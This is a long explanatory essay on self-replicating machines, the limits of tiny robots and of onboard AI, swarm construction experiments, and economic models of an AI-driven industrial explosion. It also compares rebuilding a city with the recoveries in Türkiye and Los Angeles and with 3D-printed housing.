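The same few items appear on nearly every list of parts that a replicator cannot make. They are hard for different reasons.

Bearings need precision. A good steel bearing ball is round to within about a quarter of a thousandth of a millimetre, while RepRap's nozzle is half a millimetre wide, about 2,000 times that tolerance. The steel also has to be very hard, so making the ball requires a furnace and a grinding machine, which itself needs bearings.

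A typical motor contains thin sheets of magnetic steel, strong permanent magnets, bearings, and copper wire with a coating of insulation a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. Each of these comes from a different industry. A robot that could wind its own motors would still have to buy the wire, unless it also had a copper refinery, a wire mill and a chemical plant for the coating.

Chips have extreme versions of both problems. They need exceptionally pure materials and hundreds of processing steps, and the equipment that makes them is full of lenses, motors, bearings and other chips. Their value of m in the parts formula is high. They are also light to ship, so a robot builder has little reason to make them unless it wants a machine that can reproduce in places without deliveries.

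### Why tiny machines cannot carry a large AI model

A robot the size of a person can carry a powerful computer or connect to one by radio. Both become much harder as the machine shrinks.

In December 2025, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan described some of the smallest programmable robots so far. Each measures about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, which is still about three million times the volume of a machine one micron wide. The robot swims by using an electric field to push on charged particles in the water. Its solar cells provide about 75 billionths of a watt to run everything, including a tiny computer.

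Memory is the first obstacle to putting an AI model on such a robot. A language model with a billion adjustable numbers, which is small by present standards, takes up four billion bits at four bits per number. The densest flash memory holds roughly 30 billion bits per square millimetre, so the model would need more than twice the robot's area. A square micron of this memory would hold only about 30,000 bits. Even with molecular construction, storing four billion bits in a one-micron cube of diamond would leave just 44 carbon atoms per bit and no room for the rest of the machine.

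Energy is an even tighter limit. This model performs about a billion multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. If each takes a trillionth of a joule, which is good for a current chip, the total is a thousandth of a joule. The Pennsylvania robot would have to save all its energy for 3.7 hours to produce that word. A machine with a solar cell one micron square would need about 58 days in full sunlight.

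More efficient computers could change this. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. If each multiplication erased 100 bits at that minimum energy, the micron-wide machine could produce a word every second and a half. No computer comes close to this efficiency, and the memory would still not fit in the machine.

Size is a problem for far larger machines too. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) estimated that a spacecraft with as much computing power as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. The exact weight is unreliable because the forecast depends on hardware trends from 2018 and a guess about the brain. Still, an independent self-copying probe would have to reproduce all that computing equipment in every copy.

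A tiny machine cannot easily ask a distant computer for help either. An antenna works best when it is about as long as the waves it sends and receives. Wi-Fi waves are about 12 centimetres long, whereas a micron-sized antenna suits light, which soil and concrete block. Chemical signals can pass through liquid, but they spread slowly. The typical time for a molecule to drift a distance x is

t = x² / 6D

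where D, for a small molecule in water, is about 10^-9 square metres per second. Drifting 10 microns takes less than a fiftieth of a second, but drifting one centimetre takes more than four and a half hours.

If a trillion machines each needed a separate 100-bit command every second, the central computer would also have to send 100 trillion bits a second and get each command to the right machine.

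### Local rules, broadcasts and traces

Engineers have three main ways to coordinate a group of machines without commanding each one separately. The machines can follow local rules, receive one signal meant for all of them, or respond to marks that other machines leave in the structure.

*Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* (Ewaschuk and Turney, 2005) describes a simulation in which simple machines of four types float in a liquid, each able to sense only the machines bonded to it. A short chain attracts loose machines and lines them up into a second chain, which then separates. If a chain goes a long time without meeting a loose machine, it stops copying and folds into a polygon. The polygons join to form a mesh, and the order of machines in the first chain determines the shape of the holes in the mesh. A shortage of loose machines thus switches the system from copying to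 building the mesh without a central command. However, the liquid is two-dimensional, and the loose machines are supplied ready-made.

The largest well-known experiment with real robots combined local rules with a broadcast. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University arranged 1,024 small robots called Kilobots into shapes such as a star and the letter K. They sent the same program and a picture of the shape to all the robots at once. Four stationary robots marked the starting point, and the rest worked out how far away they were by a simple rule:

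my number = 1 + the lowest number among my neighbours

A robot next to the starting point gets the number 1, the next robot out gets 2, and so on. The robots with the highest numbers, on the outside, move first. They follow the edge of the group, work out their positions from neighbours that already have theirs, and stop once they are inside the shape. No robot detects the whole group, and each can communicate only about three body widths away.

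Designers also like broadcasting as a safety measure, because machines that depend on a signal stop when it stops. Broadcasting works less well when machines need to do different things. The Kilobots avoided this problem because each robot's position gave it a different job.

In TERMES, another Harvard system from 2014, robots respond to what has already been built and do not communicate with each other. Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Nagpal took the idea from termites. Each robot climbs over the structure with a brick and looks only at the bricks around it. It adds its own if the design calls for one there and the neighbouring bricks are at suitable heights. A computer works out the rules beforehand, including a one-way route that keeps the robots from blocking each other or building a step too high to climb. The plan is the same for three robots or thirty.

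At NASA's Ames Research Center, Christine Gregg and colleagues used more central planning. In 2024 they described robots that crawl over a lattice of light, strong blocks. Two robots carried and placed the blocks from outside, while a third moved through the inside and fastened them together. The three robots finished a 256-block structure in about 100 hours, or one block every 23 minutes.

| System | Size of each robot | Number | What they did | How they dealt with errors |
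|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilobots | 3.3 cm wide | 1,024 | Formed flat shapes in about 12 hours | Neighbours detected stalled robots; shapes came out slightly warped |
| TERMES | About 18 cm long | 3 | Built small brick structures | Bricks guided robots into line; others could carry on if one failed |
| NASA lattice robots | Tens of centimetres | 3 | Placed and fastened 256 blocks in about 100 hours | The regular lattice corrected small errors in position |
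| Pennsylvania and Michigan microrobots | 0.2 × 0.3 mm | Small groups | Swam up to one body length a second and sensed temperature | No building, so no test of construction errors |

The experiments show that simple rules can coordinate a thousand robots, but the thousand Kilobots only arranged themselves on a table. The robots that built something worked in groups of three, and the smallest robots have not built anything. No one has yet combined large numbers, very small size and construction, and rebuilding a city this way would require all three. In every experiment, people made the robots and supplied any blocks the robots used.

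### Where the AI would sit

The obvious place to run a large AI model is outside the machines, on a computer with plenty of power. The model would first turn a design into instructions simple enough for the machines to follow.

The MIT system already divides the work this way, using ordinary search algorithms. A central computer converts a shape into blocks, decides the order in which to place them and finds each robot a route that avoids the others. Each robot receives a list of steps such as forward, left and up. It needs only enough memory to store the steps for its longest trip, and it communicates with the central computer only when it returns to collect another block.

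It is harder to produce local rules for machines that never receive individual routes. The TERMES software can do this for one family of structures, which the robots must be able to climb as they build. There is no general method for finding rules that will produce a given building. AI could search for such rules by testing many of them in simulation, though the results would be only as good as the simulation.

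Its second job would be to monitor the work. Reports from 10,000 machines chosen at random would be enough to measure a failure rate of 7 percent to within about half a percentage point, so it would not need to hear from every machine. But a random sample would not show where each fault was, so the machines would have to notice most faults themselves. In the plan by Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, a robot feels for the next block before stepping on it. If the block is missing, the robot goes back the way it came and reports the problem. If it cannot get back, it stays put and calls for help.

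The AI could then change the plan. Smith and colleagues' robots needed such a change when the beam they were building sagged under the weight of the robot standing on it. The planning software did not account for the sagging, and on a longer span the next block might not have fitted. A planner that measured the sag could move the robot, add a support or choose a different order of work. To do that for a whole building, it would need sensors throughout the structure and a way to send the machines new instructions before they placed many more blocks.

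## Economic models of factories that build factories

Robots that assemble other robots still depend on factories for their motors, chips and bearings, but industry as a whole makes nearly all of its own equipment. If AI-controlled robots could do all the work, industry could copy itself without people. Most estimates of how fast such an industry would grow assume ordinary factories rather than nanotechnology.

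### Three stages of growth

In Forethought's analysis of the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to begin with AI directing human workers. An AI could watch each worker through a wearable camera, give advice and coordinate whole projects. They multiply three gains: workers become about twice as productive, better-run firms produce three times as much, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over the office jobs. Together these would give a one-time increase of about tenfold in physical output. The estimate is generous, because the gains overlap (a firm is well run partly because its workers perform well) and twice as many workers would need more machines.

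In the next stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first uses data from American manufacturing, which used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce equipment worth as much as its existing capital. They think better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does the work of six manual workers earning $40,000 each, mainly because it works day and night. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of rapidly building new robot factories raises the estimate to about a year. One appendix gives "a few years" for the first doublings, which is not entirely consistent with these estimates. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

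Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and robots start by doubling once a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. After 18 doublings and slightly less than six years, there would be 262,000 times as many robots, and they would be doubling every six days. If this pattern continued, even an infinite number of doublings would take only six years, so it has to fail at some point. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive extrapolation ends with robots doubling in less than a second.

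Davidson and Hadshar look to nanotechnology and living things to judge where the acceleration might stop. Smaller organisms reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can absorb material more quickly. Bacteria may be too simple to build an economy, so the two consider animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which suggests a doubling time of days or weeks for the most advanced machines. They first called this an upper bound on speed, but one of them withdrew the term in the comments on Forethought's forum version, because engineers might do better than evolution, or flies might lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy.

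The comparison also leaves out feedstock. Flies eat fruit and rats eat grain, so plants have already collected the energy and made most of the complicated molecules. Epoch AI has also objected that we can't infer from a fast-breeding animal how hard it would be to design an equally fast machine.

### How to calculate the fastest possible growth

The robot-factory stage is easier to estimate, because governments collect data on what factories need. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from all the others. For aluminium, for example, they show the dollars of electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar of metal. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each sector holds and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he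 used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

Binder uses these tables to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes. The rate is named after John von Neumann, who also worked out the logic of self-copying machines.

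A small example shows how it works. Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines. Each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. In a year, one machine can make either 20 tonnes of steel or two new machines, and a tenth of all machines wear out. With 100 machines, the best plan is to divide them equally:

- 50 machines make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year.
- The other 50 turn that steel into 100 new machines a year.
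- 10 machines wear out, so the stock grows by 90 a year.

The growth rate is therefore 0.9 a year. New machines start making more machines immediately, so the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.9 years, or about nine months. Any other division of the machines gives slower growth. If 80 machines made steel, the remaining 20 could make only 40 new machines a year, and the stock would grow by a net 30. Unused steel would pile up.

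With hundreds of sectors, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every sector. A gives the goods each sector uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. The growth rate is g. A computer finds the value of g for which every sector's output is positive and exactly meets the demand for it. The solution also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest.

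### A doubling in about ten months

Binder adds two sectors to the tables, robots and data centres, to do the work that people do now. Everything else stays as it was in 2017, except that factories run day and night, stopping only for necessary maintenance. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling about every ten and a half months. If factories kept their present hours, it would double every 15 months. Data from other industrial countries give similar growth rates.

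The table shows what happens as Binder adds costs and delays one after another.

| Added to the model | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mines and energy supply that need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
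| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots have little effect on the growth rate because they are cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour around the clock would save about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the series' own figures imply that the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time would lengthen from ten and a half months to a year and a half. Binder nevertheless writes in the popular article that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference. The cost of computing is less certain than the cost of robots, because Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate covers a factor of 10,000.

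Mining limits growth less than people tend to expect. Copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and each halving of the copper content doubles the rock that miners must process. But the growing economy consists mostly of steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains.

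Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage would reduce the growth rate to 0.45, even at the lower costs expected by 2030. With nuclear power, the rate would be 0.50. The solar figure is optimistic, since Binder agrees that four hours of storage is not enough. The lightweight solar film in Binder's energy payback calculation could double far faster, but it still exists only as a design.

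Delays become more harmful as growth speeds up. Part 3 of Binder's series shows this with an economy that has a single sector:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

Here r is the growth rate without delays, and τ is the number of years between making a piece of equipment and putting it to work. A six-month delay lowers a rate of 0.79 to 0.59, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.37. With the two-year delay, making the equipment twice as productive would raise the rate only to 0.54.

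The same formula applies to nanotechnology. Suppose a molecular factory could make its own weight in copies every hour, but each copy took a week to deliver and connect. The number of working factories would double about every 31 hours, compared with every 42 minutes without the delay. Faster molecular machinery would hardly help, because the delay would account for nearly all of the remaining time.

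Consumption has the largest effect in the table. To estimate it, Binder uses a standard economic model in which people weigh spending now against having more later:

actual growth = (g − ρ) / η

In this formula, ρ is how much people discount the future each year, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 reproduces Binder's results. People could easily save less. Davidson and Hadshar assume in their estimates that all output is reinvested, whereas consumers now use about four-fifths of it. One of them acknowledged in the forum discussion that doublings would take five times as long if consumers kept using that share. Even so, doubling every five years would mean growth of 15 percent a year, far above the average of roughly 2 percent per person in the United States since 1870.

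### Getting there from the present economy

The ten-month figure applies to an economy that already has Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output, compared with 17 percent in that mix, and metals make up 0.6 percent, compared with nearly 7 percent.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with today's industries and calculates the best way to change their mix without letting consumption fall. Machinery and metal production would double in months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities would be the slowest of the essential sectors, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder uses utilities as a measure of the whole economy. They would take 2.4 years to double without delays and about four years with realistic ones. The next doubling would take about two more years. If people saved 30 percent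 of their income and every project had a one-year delay, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

Converting old buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Most of the buildings are houses, shops and hospitals, which people still use and which make poor factories.

In a simpler version of the model, investors set up a separate robot economy alongside the existing one. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of national income each year, and in about 12 years if they invest only 0.1 percent. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years because the robot economy soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

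These times begin when AI and robots can do all the necessary work, which they cannot do yet.

### Cheaper equipment and older methods

Binder's first two parts assume that a robot economy would keep using the methods of 2017. Part 3 drops that assumption but still uses only technology that exists or once existed. It estimates growth rates between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

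Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This alone raises the growth rate to 0.88 after delays, and it is the part Binder is most confident about. Shorter-lived equipment also helps, as it did with the solar film, because an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine.

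Old production methods can also be useful. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947. Over that period, companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed to make each tonne of steel. If robot labour were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and simple machinery could be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and much more equipment.

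These faster rates are less reliable than the ten-month estimate. They depend on the AI model Claude's judgements of how far each type of equipment could be simplified, and Binder says no empirical figures support those judgements. The calculation also combines methods from different decades that nobody has used together.

An engineer who commented on Part 3 suggested also making the factories smaller, since small machines work faster. The engineer estimated that a machine economy at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. It would make tiny goods at first, then build larger machines once it had grown. The estimate is rough because ovens and electric motors do not speed up in the same way. Still, it suggests that factories could gain some of nanotechnology's speed long before they worked with single atoms.

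### Chips, customers and regulators

Some readers of Part 1 expect chip production to limit growth. Chip plants take a long time to build, and the machines that print the most advanced chips would be especially hard to make in much larger numbers. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could build extra plants to make up for long delays. Less advanced chips would also be easier to produce in quantity.

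The reply is right about delays. If chips made up 5 percent of all equipment and arrived two years later than everything else, an extension of the formula for delays shows that the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.69. But the reply depends on chip production being able to expand at all. The input-output tables put many kinds of chip into one sector, so they cannot show whether a single specialised machine is holding up the rest. They also treat the United States as a closed economy, although it imports some of what it uses. Binder acknowledges not having studied chips in detail.

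Another reader asked who would buy all these goods if the economy kept doubling. People already want enough goods to sustain the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, which would take about seven years at 26 months each. After that, continued growth would depend on new wants or on rivalry between companies and states. Rivals might keep building factories and weapons for fear of falling behind, but producing more weapons would not make people richer.

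Regulators could slow the process. Binder's fastest estimates assume that they don't, because Part 3 removes all the time that permits now take. The slower estimates are less sensitive to such delays. If approvals and construction together took an average of two years for each new building, the growth rate would be 0.49 per year and the economy would still double in 17 months. Only a ban would stop growth. Binder argues that a ban would not last, because any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. The same argument appears in Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder. But this is a political prediction, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

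### Why most economists expect much less

Forecasts by mainstream economists are lower by a factor of ten or more. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects AI to raise world output by no more than 1 to 2 percent in total over a decade, according to *Eureka all day long*. That estimate assumes AI can do only about 5 percent of tasks more cheaply than people, a figure based partly on research from 2023, when AI was much less capable.

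Charles Jones of Stanford University expects AI to keep improving rapidly but economic growth to be modest for a decade or two. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his argument. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, engines and computers. A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has risen far less. Jones attributes this to "weak links", the parts of a process that hold back all the others. Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy, so even free and unlimited software would not increase total output much.

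In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all mental work, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent. A standard formula for production gives the same result:

output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of inputs that become free and unlimited, and σ measures how easily producers can substitute one input for another. When σ is 0.2, meaning substitution is difficult, making half of all inputs unlimited multiplies output by 1.19, and making 99 percent unlimited multiplies it by only 3.2. If s reaches 100 percent, output has no limit, because no scarce inputs remain to constrain it.

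The formula explains most of the disagreement. Jones's illustration leaves half the inputs fixed, while Binder assumes that machines can make more of everything the factories need. The arithmetic is sound on either assumption. Binder says the standard forecast amounts to a prediction that full automation will not happen, and accepts that the forecast may be right.

They also differ about what happens shortly before full automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The formula above allows only about a doubling in that case, because it assumes that nobody changes jobs. Binder's answer is better if most people can learn the remaining task, such as fitting cables, and worse if the task takes years of training or a legal licence.

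The historical evidence favours slow automation. Jones and Tonetti find that past growth depended on continually automating more tasks, while the tasks not yet automated improved slowly and held back the rest. By their provisional estimate, the economy has automated about 2 percent of its remaining tasks each year. At that pace, half of the tasks people do now would still need people in 34 years. AI that could do any job would break with this pattern, but whether and when it will arrive is a question about technology that can't be answered with either economic model. Someone who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum similarly commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

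Part of the gap also comes from measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, while most economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods at their prices. If factories made twice as many washing machines and the price halved, people would spend the same amount on them. Physical output could therefore grow much faster than total spending.

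### What would stay scarce, and who would gain

Factories that build factories could make goods very cheap without increasing the supply of land. Suppose a house costs $400,000, of which $150,000 is for the land. If robots cut the cost of building by 90 percent, the house would cost $175,000, and land would account for 86 percent of the price. The land might then become more expensive, because more people could afford to build. A country's most popular cities could still have a housing shortage even if building materials were almost unlimited.

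Human attention would also remain scarce. People have only so many hours to listen to a singer or look after a child, and Binder expects services that depend on a person to become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Legal rights would be scarce because governments deliberately limit them. Permission to build on a site, a mining licence or a patent on a machine could be worth more than the machine itself. This would be especially true of a nanofactory that could make another, because once copies cost little, most of the value would lie in the right to make them, as with software.

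If robots could do nearly every job for less than people, wages would be a poor way to share the gains. Income would go mainly to the owners of machines, land and rights, and those who owned the first machines would have a lasting advantage. If everyone reinvests at the same rate, each owner's share stays the same as the economy grows. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, and the absolute gap between them also doubles every year.

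Binder also worries about power within countries. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over them. A state that lived off automated factories could ignore its people, as some rulers with large oil revenues do now. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that growth involving the whole industrial base would spread power more widely, beyond a few AI companies, than advances in software alone. It might also give a larger role to China and the Gulf states, which have strong industries and permissive regulation.

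The public could share in the gains by owning some of the machines early on, but paying out the income would reduce its share of them. Suppose a public fund starts with 10 percent of all machines, and everyone else reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. If the fund also reinvests everything, it keeps its 10 percent but pays people nothing. If it pays out half of its returns, the fund and its payments become seven times as large in five years, but its share of all machines falls to 1.5 percent.

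## What it would take to rebuild a city

Cheap factories that copied themselves would still need materials, energy and somewhere to build. An estimate for a city of a million people shows how long each would take to supply, and two recent disasters provide a comparison.

### The weight of a city

*Nested economies of scale in global city mass* (Huang and Lu, 2025) combines maps of buildings, roads and paving to estimate the mass of more than 3,000 cities. It estimates a world average of 205 tonnes of built structures per person. The average is 172 tonnes in the 100 most populous cities and 252 tonnes in the others, because people in large cities share more of their roads and buildings.

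A round figure of 100 tonnes per person, or 100 million tonnes for the whole city, is therefore low, since it would cover the buildings and only some of the streets. According to *Weighing the global built environment*, the world's buildings contain about 547 billion tonnes of material, or nearly 70 tonnes per person. Rebuilding a city of average weight would take roughly twice as long as the times given below.

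### Energy for a million people

The time needed to supply the energy is

time = mass × energy per kilogram / power

This calculation uses assumed values of about 1 megajoule per kilogram to make concrete and about 30 to make polymers (plastics). If the builders had 1,000 square kilometres of solar panels, a square about 32 kilometres on each side, and the panels delivered 40 watts per square metre as Binder's plastic film would, they would have 40 gigawatts of power.

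- A concrete city needs 10^11 kilograms × 10^6 joules = 10^17 joules, which the panels supply in 29 days.
- A polymer city of the same weight needs 3 × 10^18 joules, which takes 2.4 years.

Forty gigawatts is about 30 times the electricity that a million Americans use. With only the amount those million people use, the concrete city would take 2.4 years to build and the polymer city about 71 years, so builders would have to expand the power supply first. If Binder's complete system of panels, batteries and power lines doubled every 16 days, it would grow from one gigawatt to 40 in about 12 weeks.

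### When faster copying stops helping

Suppose the 40-gigawatt power supply is ready and the builders start as one kilogram of self-copying machines. Copying a kilogram takes 10 megajoules, as it does for bacteria. The machines multiply until they use all the power, then stop copying and use the same power to build the city.

| Doubling time | Mass of machines that uses all the power | Time to reach that mass | Total time for a concrete city | Total time for a polymer city |
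|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 350 tonnes | 18 minutes | 29 days | 2.4 years |
| 1 hour | 21,000 tonnes | 1 day | 30 days | 2.4 years |
| 1 day | 500,000 tonnes | 29 days | 58 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 week | 3.5 million tonnes | 32 weeks | 8 months | 3 years |

Machines that copied themselves every minute instead of every hour would finish rebuilding a city only one day sooner. Copying speed matters if a doubling takes a week, but if it takes less than about a day, the power supply limits how fast the machines can build.

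Deliveries could be just as limiting. To finish in 29 days, the concrete city would need 40 tonnes of material every second, or 96 25-tonne lorries a minute, day and night. Crushed rubble could replace some of those loads. The polymer city would need only about three lorries a minute, but it would weigh roughly a quarter as much as all the plastic the world makes in a year.

Heat is another problem. If all 40 gigawatts became heat in a city of 200 square kilometres, each square metre would receive 200 watts, about as much as the average sunlight in a sunny place. People could live with that for a month. Building the concrete city in one day would release about 5,800 watts per square metre, nearly six times as much as midday sunlight. Some of the energy would stay in the new materials, and factories outside the city could release much of the rest there, but the finished parts would then have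 to be transported into the city.

### Stronger, lighter materials

A polymer that takes 30 times as much energy per kilogram as concrete saves energy only if the polymer city weighs less than a thirtieth as much as the concrete one. At a tenth of the weight, the polymer city would need a tenth of the deliveries but would take 87 days, three times as long as the concrete one. Diamond made at Phoenix's figure of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would save energy only if it weighed less than 1/900 as much as the concrete it replaced.

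Some of a city's weight is also useful. A wind of 50 metres per second can pull up on a roof with a force equal to the weight of about 150 kilograms per square metre, so a very light roof needs strong anchors. Foundations and embankments are heavy partly because gravel is cheap and stays in place.

### Türkiye after the earthquakes

The earthquakes of February 2023 destroyed more than 313,000 buildings in Türkiye and left about 100 million cubic metres of debris, according to *Two years on* (2025), a report by the United Nations Development Programme. If a cubic metre of rubble weighs a little over a tonne, the debris weighed about as much as the imaginary city.

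Construction began quickly. *Following the earthquake in Türkiye*, published by the country's Directorate of Communications, reports that the first foundations were laid in 15 days and the first keys handed over in 45. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had promised 319,000 homes within a year, and the government had delivered 201,431 in just under two years, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. Meanwhile, the authorities put up some 645,000 tents and 220,000 containers, according to *Türkiye nears completion of massive post-quake reconstruction effort* in Hürriyet Daily News.

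Turkey's government counted 455,000 finished homes and workplaces by the end of 2025. TRT World's *Turkish president hails 'largest reconstruction mobilisation' as 455,000th disaster home delivered* quotes Erdoğan as saying that 200,000 people were working on 3,481 sites. The main opposition leader said in bne IntelliNews' *Opposition condemns “shame” of Turkey’s “container cities” three years on* (2026) that only about a third of 650,000 promised homes were complete, while the government's count would be 70 percent of that total.

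If the government's figure is right, builders delivered about 254,000 units in the third year, or roughly nine months of one person's labour per unit. This excludes the labour of making the cement and steel.

Thousands of completed homes in the city of Antakya stood empty because workers had not finished the infrastructure, Turkish Minute reported. Three years after the earthquakes, between 270,000 and 360,000 people were still living in containers, depending on the source. In June the World Bank (2026) approved another loan to help build 3,000 rural homes for families in temporary shelters.

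Clearing the debris also required planning. A UNDP project spent a year mapping debris sites, finding places for two recycling plants and training people to handle asbestos. It also supplied three mobile crushers.

Even so, 455,000 units at three people each would house more than a million people, so in about three years ordinary builders did something comparable to housing the imaginary city. They could draw on the rest of the country's industry and did not replace every road and pipe. Supplying the energy to build the polymer city would alone take 2.4 years. Self-copying machines would therefore be much faster only if they used materials that take little energy to make, or had far more than 40 gigawatts of power.

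### Los Angeles after the fires

The state planned and organised much of the rebuilding in Türkiye, but individual owners made most of the decisions in Los Angeles, where fires destroyed about 16,250 structures in January 2025. *Wildfire Recovery Accelerating in LA County, New Report Shows* (Alin, 2026) describes a county report which found that 26.7 percent of the destroyed structures had rebuilding permits and 0.47 percent, or about 76, were finished. According to the report, permitting was as fast as in the fastest recoveries from other American wildfires.

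Permits took 79 days on average, only about an eighth of the 22 months between the fires and November 2026. That month, Crosstown's *To build or not to build in the Pacific Palisades* (2026) found that the city had certified just 76 rebuilt properties in Pacific Palisades as ready to live in. Officials had issued 1,055 building permits there in the first ten months of the year, compared with about 50 in a normal year.

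Money was a bigger obstacle for many owners. Karl Susman, an insurance broker, told Crosstown that policies covered on average 50 to 70 percent of what owners needed. He estimated that rebuilding would cost $400 to $500 per square foot if only one house had burned. Robert Bridges, a property specialist at the University of Southern California who lost a home in the fire, put the actual cost at $1,200 to $1,500. Too few builders were available to replace a whole neighbourhood, and Susman had heard of contractors asking for $50,000 to move a customer up the list.

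Cheap automated construction would help here, because an insurance policy that covers half of today's rebuilding cost would cover all of it if the cost fell to a tenth. The machines would also end the wait for contractors. They would do less to shorten the 79 days, and they would not help families decide whether to return to a place where the library and the neighbours are gone.

### What printing a house saves

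3D-printed housing is a small test of what happens when a machine takes over one part of construction. A computer-controlled nozzle builds the walls from layers of concrete. *Big print job* (Boisseau, 2025) estimates from builders' data that the parts of a house that printing replaces make up about 20 percent of its cost. Most of the rest goes on foundations, roofs, windows, wiring and plumbing. Even free walls could therefore save no more than about 20 percent, yet some companies and researchers claim savings of 20 to 30 percent. Two people running printing companies told Boisseau that their walls were not yet cheaper than concrete blocks.

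The most detailed results come from three houses in Dundalk, Ireland. RTÉ's *3D printed home like 'winning the lottery', says homeowner* gives the builder's own figures:

| | Printed | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Working days for the walls | 18, including 12 of printing | 44 |
| Working days for the whole project | 132 | 203 |
| Cost per house, before tax | About €253,000 | About the same |

Building the walls faster accounts for only 26 of the 71 days saved. The other 45 must have come from other parts of the project, or from an overestimate of how long conventional building takes. Even if a printer finished the walls instantly, 114 days of work would remain.

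Printing times vary. Trock (2026), in *This 3-Story Apartment Building Was 3D Printed In Just Over A Month*, reports 34 days for a block of flats in France. A resident of Wolf Ranch, a development of 100 printed houses in Texas, watched three go up across the street and told Boisseau that each took at least 55 days to print.

The method is spreading from a very small base. Boisseau cites a count of 356 printed buildings worldwide since 2013, nearly half of them built in 2024. Students have since moved into six printed buildings in Holstebro, Denmark (Quirke, 2026, *How we built Europe’s largest printed housing project*). Builders finished printing the first such house approved by Los Angeles County in September 2026 (Quirke, 2026, *Los Angeles County approves first printed home*). A company in Iowa, however, tore down a printed house that had cracked and failed a strength test.

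*3D Concrete Printed Construction Systems Part 2*, a report for the US housing department (HUD), explains why approval of printed buildings is slow. American building codes spell out how to build with timber but not with a printer, so engineers have had to demonstrate the safety of nearly every printed building separately. It is also unclear who pays for a defective wall, or how an inspector can tell a harmless crack from a dangerous one. Walls built by molecular machines would raise the same questions about a material with no track record.

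### Jobs for small machines and jobs for cranes

HUD gives the printer's typical weight as 19 tons, and a crane has to lift it into place. Very small machines could not easily take over that kind of work, but they might do other jobs better.

The machines have the greatest advantage where the work depends on surface area. Suppose a city has 500 square metres of exposed surface per resident, and machines give all of it a protective coating a hundredth of a millimetre thick. The coating would weigh about 5,000 tonnes, a 20,000th of the city's weight. At 30 megajoules per kilogram, the 40-gigawatt supply could provide the energy in about an hour.

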